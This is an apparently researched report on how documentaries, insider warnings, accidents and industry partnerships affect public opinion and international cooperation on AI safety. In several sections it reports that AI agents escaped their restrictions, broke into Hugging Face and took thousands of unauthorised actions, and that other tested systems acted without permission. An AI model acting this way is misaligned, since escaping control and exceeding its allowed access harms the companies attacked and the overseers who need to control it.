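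Online video has the same weakness and a bigger potential audience. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a campaign led by video creators, including the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people presumably subscribe to several of them, so the number of individuals is smaller. The campaign asks people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A petition improves on a view count in one respect, because it records what people want.

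For an international agreement, people also need to know what the other country's public has seen. Soviet television first showed *The Day After* in 1987, so American and Soviet viewers did not see it together. *The AI Doc* (2026) faces a higher barrier in China, because Netflix does not operate there and lists the film's sound and subtitles only in English and Latin American Spanish. The film might convince Americans that other Americans are worried, but it can do little to convince them that people in China are, or to convince people in China that Americans are.

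### The AI Doc

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Roher appears on screen as an expectant father trying to find out what sort of world his child will live in. He interviews people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, then people who expect it to cure diseases, and finally the heads of three leading AI companies, who do not reassure him.

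The producers wanted a film that their parents and neighbours could follow. Producer Jonathan Wang recalled a colleague describing it as a first date, meant to interest people enough for a second. Another producer, Daniel Kwan, hoped viewers would leave certain only that they did not want AI to continue on its current path. Roher can sound less like a campaigner. In *The AI Doc*, Turner quotes him warning against people who make "bold proclamations" and saying that people have agency over how they use the technology, which is a point about personal choice rather than international agreement.

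The Center for Humane Technology attached a campaign, the Human Movement, to the film. The center's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* urged people to take friends to the cinema, talk about the film using a discussion guide and then join the movement online. When the film reached Netflix on 15 September, the center's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) called for "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives".

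The movement asks for many things besides an international agreement. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* sets out seven principles, only one of which calls for internationally agreed limits on AI. The others cover matters such as safety testing, companies' legal duties, jobs and personal data, on which the US Congress or a state legislature could act alone. This breadth probably helps the movement recruit, but it also means the movement could win most of what it wants without international cooperation.

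The cinema release was small. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), the film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 in its first weekend and about $1.27 million in two weeks. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 tickets, about a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. Kwan had encouraged people to see the film in a cinema to feel the presence of others laughing, crying and gasping, but the opening weekend works out at around 70 tickets per cinema over three days, so many of them must have sat among empty seats.

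Netflix greatly increased the number of people who could watch. The Center wrote of "hundreds of millions", but that refers to people with access, and it is unknown how many of them have watched.

A small audience might still matter if it included people with influence over policy. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, held a screening in Washington on the opening night. The Alliance's *Screening of The AI Doc* lists a discussion afterwards with speakers from the Alliance and two other campaign groups, Encode and Humans First. All of the speakers were advocates, and it is unclear without a guest list whether any lawmakers came.

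In May, Siskind and Gormely (2026) told congressional staff in *The One Movie You Have to See* that they needed to watch the film. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is hawkish on national security and that the Center lists as an ally. Their article shows how differently allies can read the same film. They admired it partly for raising the question of whether "we can keep the most powerful AI models in American hands". A staff member who took that as the main lesson might want tighter export controls on China, but not necessarily a treaty with it. JD Vance's response to *AI 2027* raised the same difficulty.

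There seems to be no survey of the film's viewers like the ones for *The Day After*, so its effect on opinion is unknown. Trends in national polls can't measure that effect either. The latest rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's awareness figures, for example, is equivalent to more than 25 million American adults, far more than saw the film in cinemas. Other things were also frightening people by then. When Democracy Now! interviewed Roher and Harris in October (*The AI Doc*, 2026), it pointed to AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release.

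One of those incidents already has its own film. In July, AI agents created by OpenAI researchers escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes *AI Gone Wild*, the Netflix documentary about the attack, which came out on 12 October. *The AI Doc* took two and a half years to make, and its producers avoided news stories because they would become outdated. A film made in three months can reach people while they are still talking about the event. If concern rises afterwards, though, it will be very hard to separate the film's effect from that of the attack.

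### Does The AI Doc spread hype?

Emily Bender, a linguist who thinks that companies exaggerate what AI can do, appears in the film and is one of its harshest critics. In January 2026, after the film's first showings at the Sundance festival, Muldowney and Bender (2026) called it a vehicle for hype in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. They argue that people who predict extinction and people who predict miracles both make AI seem more powerful than it is, which suits the companies selling it. Roher moves from one group to the other but, in their view, never questions the shared assumption that AI is so powerful.

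Muldowney and Bender also accuse Roher of failing to check facts. One interviewee says that AI makes images "from scratch", and Roher does not point out that the systems learned from enormous collections of images that other people had made. Another says that because language models learn patterns in text, AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Muldowney and Bender prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that premiered at the same festival. Veatch covers the links between early statistics and eugenics, the workers behind AI systems and the damage to the environment.

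*The AI Doc*'s makers say they tried hard to be fair. Ted Tremper, another producer, said the team filmed more than 40 people, held background interviews with over 100 and collected 3,300 pages of transcripts. They asked everyone how a film about AI could go wrong, and some said by giving too little attention to the view that the whole thing is hype. Tremper also said that the makers of leaded petrol and asbestos hid the dangers of their products, whereas the heads of AI companies say openly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. He accepted that they have their own reasons for hyping it.

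Muldowney and Bender are right that interviewing a wide range of people doesn't replace checking what they say. A viewer who comes away believing that AI makes pictures out of nothing is perhaps more concerned but understands less. Later events have undercut their broader claim that much of what the film's interviewees fear is imaginary technology. Six months after they made it, OpenAI's agents took some 17,000 actions on another company's systems without anyone's permission. This was far from human extinction, but it was a real case of AI systems escaping control.

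For an international agreement, the objection about companies may matter more than the one about accuracy. If viewers conclude that AI is immensely powerful and that only a few executives understand it, they may leave the decisions to those executives. The producers wanted the opposite, and a survey of viewers could show whether they succeeded.

### How long the effect of a film lasts

Researchers have studied films about climate change more thoroughly, and followed some viewers for long enough to see the effects fade. *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which a sudden change in ocean currents freezes much of the northern hemisphere, most resembles *The Day After* in style. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Some of that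 gap may have existed before they saw it, because people who care about the climate are more likely to choose such a film. About one adult in ten saw it, and Leiserowitz found no shift in the views of the public as a whole.

British researchers led by Thomas Lowe questioned people in Norwich before and after they watched the same film. Viewers became more worried about climate change and more motivated to act, yet they thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They seem to have associated such events with fiction after watching New York freeze within days. A film about AI could have the same problem, particularly if its most dramatic scenes resemble *The Terminator*.

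*An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary built around a lecture by the former US vice-president Al Gore, is more like *The AI Doc*, but it earned about $24 million in American cinemas, nearly 20 times as much. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that people who had just seen it knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions. When she checked on a group of students a month later, their willingness had not necessarily led them to act.

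The economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for a cut in emissions elsewhere to make up for the buyer's own. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. This is unusually good evidence that a film changed behaviour, because the two kinds of area had followed similar patterns at other times. But Jacobsen found little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

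Rachel Howell found an even shorter-lived effect when she followed viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film about a ruined world in 2055. They left the cinema more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could do something. Ten to fourteen weeks later, these gains had disappeared. Most of the viewers were already concerned about the climate, so they may have been returning to a high starting point.

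A treaty takes years to negotiate, so the Human Movement needs to recruit viewers before their concern fades. Its success will depend on how many are still active after a few months, which is hard to predict from the number who sign up in the week they see the film.

A film can also lose support for its cause if people associate the film with one party. Gore was a Democrat who had run for president. Polls by the Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 59% in 2006 to 35% in 2009. A recession and the arguments over climate bills in Congress probably explain much of the fall, and there is no good way to estimate how much Gore contributed. The makers of *The AI Doc* deliberately kept party politics out of their film, and Kwan said that people on the left and the right both want something done about AI. A US treaty needs a two-thirds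 vote in the Senate, which in practice requires support from both parties.

### Slaughterbots

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, made the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* to support a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In the opening scene, a company director presents tiny drones that recognise a person's face and kill with an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of them to murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the component technologies already exist and that there is still time to prevent such weapons.

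Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, the same week that a group of government experts held its first formal meeting on such weapons under a United Nations convention. It also spread quickly online and drew more than two million views. It could therefore influence the public and diplomats at the same time, and unlike *The Day After*, it was tied to a specific proposal.

Nine years later, the talks have not produced a treaty. Countries agreed on non-binding principles in 2019, and later asked the experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a conference in 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any country that is developing these weapons can block a ban. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution calling for more talks, with Russia among the three against.

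The failure came despite majority public opposition to such weapons. The polling company Ipsos found that 56% of people in 23 countries opposed them in January 2017, before the film came out, and that 61% did across 26 countries at the end of 2018. The set of countries changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the film. Few people seem to have cared enough about the issue to vote on it, and Russian voters had little means of forcing their government to change its position.

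Some experts also thought the film exaggerated. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies autonomous weapons, argued that governments would develop defences against small drones and would be unlikely to let terrorists have so many. Russell and his colleagues replied that the danger was real. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have used cheap explosive drones in enormous numbers, most of them under human control. The war made part of the film look more realistic, but armies also learned from it how useful such weapons are, which gave governments another reason to keep them.

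## Warnings from scientists and company staff, and accidents

Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, which gave viewers of *Slaughterbots* a reason to trust him, but he was also openly campaigning for a ban, and people expect campaigners to sound alarmed. A warning from someone inside an AI company can be more persuasive, because insiders see things that outsiders don't and may lose money by speaking out.

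In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasiveness. Participants read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued for tougher or more lenient courts. The criminal convinced hardly anyone when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones.

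It is reasonable to respond this way. How far a warning should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is doing something very dangerous. A campaigner would be 90% likely to speak out if the danger were real and 80% likely if it were not, so the campaigner's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. An employee with valuable shares would be 10% likely to speak out if the danger were real and 2% likely if it were not, so the employee's warning should raise the estimate to about 36%.

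These numbers are invented and don't account for the company's size. If each of 5,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm over nothing, at least one almost certainly would. A single resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and whether colleagues agree matters a great deal.

### Open letters, 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. Russell, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed early, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. No major company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

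In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google so he could speak freely. Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter, but this statement was much easier for them to sign because it didn't ask them to do anything.

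Eight days later UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. The sentence may have encouraged him, but he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street the week before it came out, and they could have persuaded him without help from the public.

The Future of Life Institute organised another statement in October 2025, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* (Shapiro, 2025) reports that the ban would be lifted only with broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built and controlled safely, and with significant public approval. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

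Campaigners usually want public opinion to bring about a ban, but under the second condition it could also keep one in place. In a poll the institute published, 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. If opinion stayed like that, a ban already in force would continue. For an international ban, governments would have to agree on whose approval counted and how to measure it in countries without free polling.

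Public concern about AI rose in 2023, the year of the two warnings, and stayed high. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025. The rise can't be attributed to the warnings alone, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and millions of people tried it in the following months.

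Political attention did not last as long. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described 2023 and 2024 as the peak of worry about AI risk, and thought that sensational warnings had made a backlash inevitable. The Pew figures suggest that ordinary Americans were still about as worried in 2025. AI risk had probably become less salient, especially among politicians.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

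On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were stuck in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

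Speaking out cost him money. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on aligning AI with human intentions, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Benton had also left, "to hold AI companies accountable".

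Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Earlier resignations had reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post explaining why he left OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had roughly one million views in 48 hours.

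View counts exaggerate how many people took in the message. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can add several views. The 150 million views also belong only to the first post in Coxon's thread of seven. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published the same day, reproduced a later post in which he said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That post had 24.1 million views, about a sixth as many as the first.

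News coverage spread the warning well beyond X. A resignation suits journalists because it has a date, a named person and a conflict with a powerful company. Coxon gave interviews straight away, including one to CNN's Anderson Cooper, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. Responses then kept the story in the news for most of a week. Hubinger's agreement made news on Wednesday, politicians' reactions on Thursday, and Amodei's essay on Saturday. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown on Sunday, and China's foreign ministry answered Amodei on Monday.

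Politicians from both US parties responded to the warning within about 48 hours. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The speed suggests the warning drew more political attention to AI risk, but some of the activity would have happened anyway. Bernie Sanders, for example, was already working on his bill.

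Interest in the post fell quickly. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views on 13 September. If that is right, the post gained about 75 million views a day in its first two days and about six million a day in the next three. Views of one post are a crude measure of public opinion, since by then people could read about Amodei's essay instead. Polls from September and October are a better guide.

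### Calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, as described by ABC News, every leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, which Anthropic had already decided to do, with desks, badges and laptops. The US government would let companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments so that companies in China did not speed up while American ones slowed down. Altman quickly promised to admit evaluators as well, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

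In January Amodei had argued that substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He said he changed his mind because of events inside the industry, namely AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coxon's resignation and the reaction to it may have affected when he published, but he said he had become convinced over several months.

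Altman proposed a deal between the United States and China in an interview with Fortune on 11 September. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports that Altman thought the deal could fit on one page. It would set rules for developing and testing AI, and alignment standards that each country would have to meet before going further. Both countries or an international body would then check that neither was breaking the rules or getting too far ahead. Altman thought banning AI from improving itself would probably not be enough.

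He appealed to the two presidents' interests. He said that neither country should risk losing control of AI to beat the other, and that Trump and Xi would share a Nobel Peace Prize if they cooperated. His argument did not involve voters, and it is closer to the view that states cooperate out of self-interest than to the campaigners' view that public pressure leads them to cooperate. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts did not expect the presidents to accept a slowdown. At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed only on a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

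### Accidents

Over the summer of 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, some against other companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

These incidents may explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Sharma had. Garfinkle (2026) argues in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old, but people had finally become scared enough to believe it. Forlini thinks the Hugging Face attack gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong. Sharma left before the incidents, and Coxon left the same company seven months later, after they had happened. Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views in its first two days.

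The comparison is suggestive, but Coxon also had the support of well-placed colleagues and gave a round of interviews. The July letter followed the Hugging Face attack much more closely and had far more signatories, yet it attracted less attention. An accident probably makes people more willing to believe a warning, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice it.

Nuclear power has a longer record of accidents and of polls that repeat the same question. In 1977, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants, according to polls by CBS News and the New York Times. Approval fell to 46% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, and was 34% in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. By 2008 it had recovered to 57%, but fell to 43% after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Other things changed between these polls, especially in the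 22 years from 1986 to 2008. Still, the pattern suggests a serious accident can shift opinion for years, whereas interest in Coxon's post dropped within days.

Chernobyl also led to international agreement quickly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one on helping each other afterwards. Officials and experts drafted both over the summer. The public was frightened, but governments also had their own reason to want early warning of fallout.

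The conventions are good evidence for Chatham House's view that cooperation may need a crisis. However, they did not limit the reactors a country could build. Although they are binding, their content is closer to the US-China channel for AI incidents than to the ban that ControlAI wants.

### Alarm without a remedy

Forlini objected that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon named no project to shut down, proposed no law, and published no emails or screenshots showing that managers had ignored a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting".

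Documents can make an insider's warning more specific. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked files showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress therefore knew exactly which programme to end, and did so in 2015.

Part of this criticism is unfair to Coxon. His main claim was about what AI researchers believe, and colleagues confirmed it under their own names. But Forlini is right that voters can't press a government to do something until someone tells them what it is. A warning that offers no solution may also discourage the people it frightens, as Johanna's results on hopeful articles suggest.

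The 2023 letters suggest one reason warnings are often vague. People who agree that a danger exists may disagree about the remedy, so each specific demand leaves some of them unwilling to sign. The heads of the leading companies, for example, did not sign the pause letter.

### Suspicion and disagreement

When a company's head gives the warning, many people wonder what the company gains. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public in September 2026, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, much as Muldowney and Bender do, that talk of extinction helps sell the product. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

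Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, so a slowdown could help preserve its lead. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry police itself, an objection that someone could share while believing everything Amodei says about the danger. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticises Amodei for not going far enough, noting his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Amodei later proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November.

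The suspicion applies much less to Coxon, who gave up his shares. But Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, questions whether Coxon was an ordinary insider in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel says that Coxon feared AI long before he joined either company and that an organised network helped him publicise his resignation. If so, his warning is weaker evidence of what he saw at work, because he might have given it anyway. Goertzel's account would not explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon while they still worked at Anthropic.

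Experts also disagree about the danger itself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI will cause extinction by 2030. He accepts that Coxon can report what people at the two companies think, but not that this makes him an authority on humanity's fate. A senior Pentagon official also dismissed the warning. But Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

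In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Nolan compares the 10% figure with Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey set no deadline. The survey also came four years earlier, and AI has progressed rapidly since then, so its results may no longer reflect what researchers think.

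### Beijing's reading of Amodei's essay

Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and he called for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

On 14 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run newspaper Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China.

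Chinese officials objected to a plan under which China would slow down while the United States kept its lead, but they had not rejected cooperation on safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, who said the day after Guo's reply that there was a growing need for such cooperation.

Amodei may have needed the passages on chips to persuade Americans who fear China more than they fear AI, but they also gave Beijing a reason to see his safety concerns as a pretext. A warning that builds support for a slowdown in one country can make the other country less willing to join it, especially when the person giving the warning runs a company that would benefit from the restrictions.

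## Public-private partnerships

Amodei's plan for slowing AI would require companies to open their offices to outside evaluators, with government support. Governments and companies have worked together on AI safety in smaller ways for years through public-private partnerships. The term usually refers to projects such as toll roads, which a company builds and runs under a government contract. In AI, people use it more loosely, sometimes for bodies that have no government members.

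A public-private partnership can inform the public, bring rivals together or set commitments. Suppose four factories discharge waste into a river. Together with the town council, they could post each week's pollution level on a sign by the bridge. They could hold monthly meetings where the four managers, who normally never speak, compare filters. Or they could promise to halve their waste within two years. Residents learn something new only from the sign. Their anger might prompt the meetings and the promise, but the mayor could also arrange both by phoning the managers.

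Campaigners argue that international cooperation on AI safety begins with informing the public, who then press governments to act. The public-private partnerships that inform people therefore matter most to this argument. If other partnerships succeed while the public knows little about them, that supports the rival view that experts and officials start cooperation.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Google's DeepMind (2016) said in its announcement that the founders hoped to "advance public understanding of AI" and to work out best practices. The companies pledged an undisclosed sum for several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, but Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, one of the first co-chairs, told Xconomy that the partnership would be "fiercely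 independent". Apple soon joined, and in 2017 the board added six members from non-profits, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Partnership on AI has produced most of its work for professionals, including a critical report on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and guidelines for companies that make or share AI-generated video. Its most useful contribution to public understanding was probably the AI Incident Database, which it launched in 2020. Anyone can search it for cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. But people who search it are presumably already interested in AI, and nobody seems to have measured whether the partnership taught the wider public anything.

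The Partnership on AI brought rivals together, and for a time it had both American and Chinese members. The Chinese search company Baidu joined in 2018 but left in 2020. Access Now, a digital rights group, also left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a useful older model because it has both made films for the public and worked quietly with governments. Media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn founded it in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

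*Last Best Chance*, a 45-minute drama that NTI produced in 2005, follows terrorists who obtain nuclear material and build bombs while the US president struggles to stop them. NTI used the film to call on governments to secure nuclear material faster. It gave away DVDs, and the American channel HBO broadcast the film that October. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had already agreed in February to speed up this work in Russia, so the film can't have prompted their agreement.

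NTI's next film, *Nuclear Tipping Point*, features Nunn, the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and the former defence secretary William Perry, who by then all wanted a world without nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Documentary on Global Nuclear Dangers Screened at White House* (2010) reports that President Obama hosted a screening on 6 April 2010 and discussed the nuclear threat with the four men. Two days later he signed a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The following week he welcomed leaders from dozens of countries to the first Nuclear Security Summit.

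The film probably didn't help bring about the treaty or the summit, because the policy came first. NTI's *White House Hosts Screening of Nuclear Tipping Point* notes that the film excerpts a speech Obama had given in Prague a year earlier, where he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons and announced the summit. The agreements that countries signed at the summit had also taken years. One of them, listed in Nuclear Security Summit's *2010 Other Summit Documents*, amended a plutonium deal that the United States and Russia had made in 2000.

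The four men may have influenced Obama earlier, through a newspaper article they wrote in 2007. Ploughshares' *Four Statesmen Documentary Highlights the Dangers of Nuclear Weapons* credits the article with starting a movement that the film's producers hoped to take further. The producers offered the public free DVDs, but NTI also held a reception, screening and dinner for "key policy makers" in Washington in May 2010, according to its *Nuclear Tipping Point Washington, DC*.

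NTI's projects with governments are better evidence of what a partnership can achieve, and they did not depend on a public campaign. In 2002 a research institute near Belgrade held 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least two bombs. The US government wanted to move it to Russia, but the Yugoslav government also wanted help with the institute's radioactive waste, which the US would not pay for. NTI offered $5 million for the clean-up, and the uranium left under armed guard. Publicity would have endangered the operation, so the governments kept it secret until it was over.

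NTI also offered $50 million in 2006 towards an international reserve of nuclear fuel if governments contributed $100 million. A country that can rely on such a reserve has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. Governments did so, and the reserve's storage site opened in Kazakhstan in 2017.

These projects show that some international cooperation doesn't need public pressure. But they required little of the countries involved. Yugoslavia gave up uranium it hardly needed, and the fuel reserve takes nothing from anyone. No charity could buy a pause in AI development in the same way, because too much money is at stake.

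### Company promises and compliance

In May 2023, as public concern about AI was rising, the White House invited the heads of four AI companies to discuss the technology's risks. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) summarises them. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft and label AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to support efforts to help citizens understand AI.

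Lawyers at Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitments did not specify what the tests should involve or who should run them. Such commitments can therefore look like progress even if nobody changes what they do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done to keep their promises by the end of 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and gave a point only where the company had published evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

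Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. That doesn't prove their security was bad, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The average for labelling AI-generated content, 92%, was flattering because half the companies did not make models that produce images or sound, so they had nothing to label.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. This may partly reflect a strict standard, since companies publish a great deal about their products. Still, companies promised both the Partnership on AI and the White House that they would educate the public, and there is no good evidence that the public learned much in either case.

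The audit also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that scored 80% might have scored the same without signing, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they did differently as a result. Nor can the audit show whether joining the Frontier Model Forum raised companies' scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its six members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. The Forum's published guidance on meeting such commitments may have helped, but its members are also among the richest AI companies, and the four founders already had the most experience of building powerful models.

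The Forum mainly brings rivals together. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so the members had reason to share this information even without public pressure. However, all six members were American, so their meetings could not build trust between American and Chinese developers.

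At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of safety commitments, including Zhipu AI from China and companies from South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Zhipu, which the US government had put on a trade blacklist that January, was not among them.

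The promise to stop is the most demanding and also the easiest to rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its own policy a pledge to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It argued that pausing would achieve little while its competitors carried on. An agreement that also bound those competitors might solve this problem, which one company cannot solve with a promise of its own.

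Public pressure can make a promise harder for a company to ignore. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and in August 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. Without the commitments, the protesters would have had no agreed standard to hold Google to.

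### Why companies took part

The immediate reason companies signed in both Washington and Seoul was that governments invited them. Public concern may well have prompted the invitations, since politicians had seen the polls and warnings in 2023. The companies also knew that laws might follow if they refused. Apple's timing suggests a more commercial motive. It didn't sign with the others in 2023, when public concern was rising, but did in July 2024, soon after announcing its own AI product.

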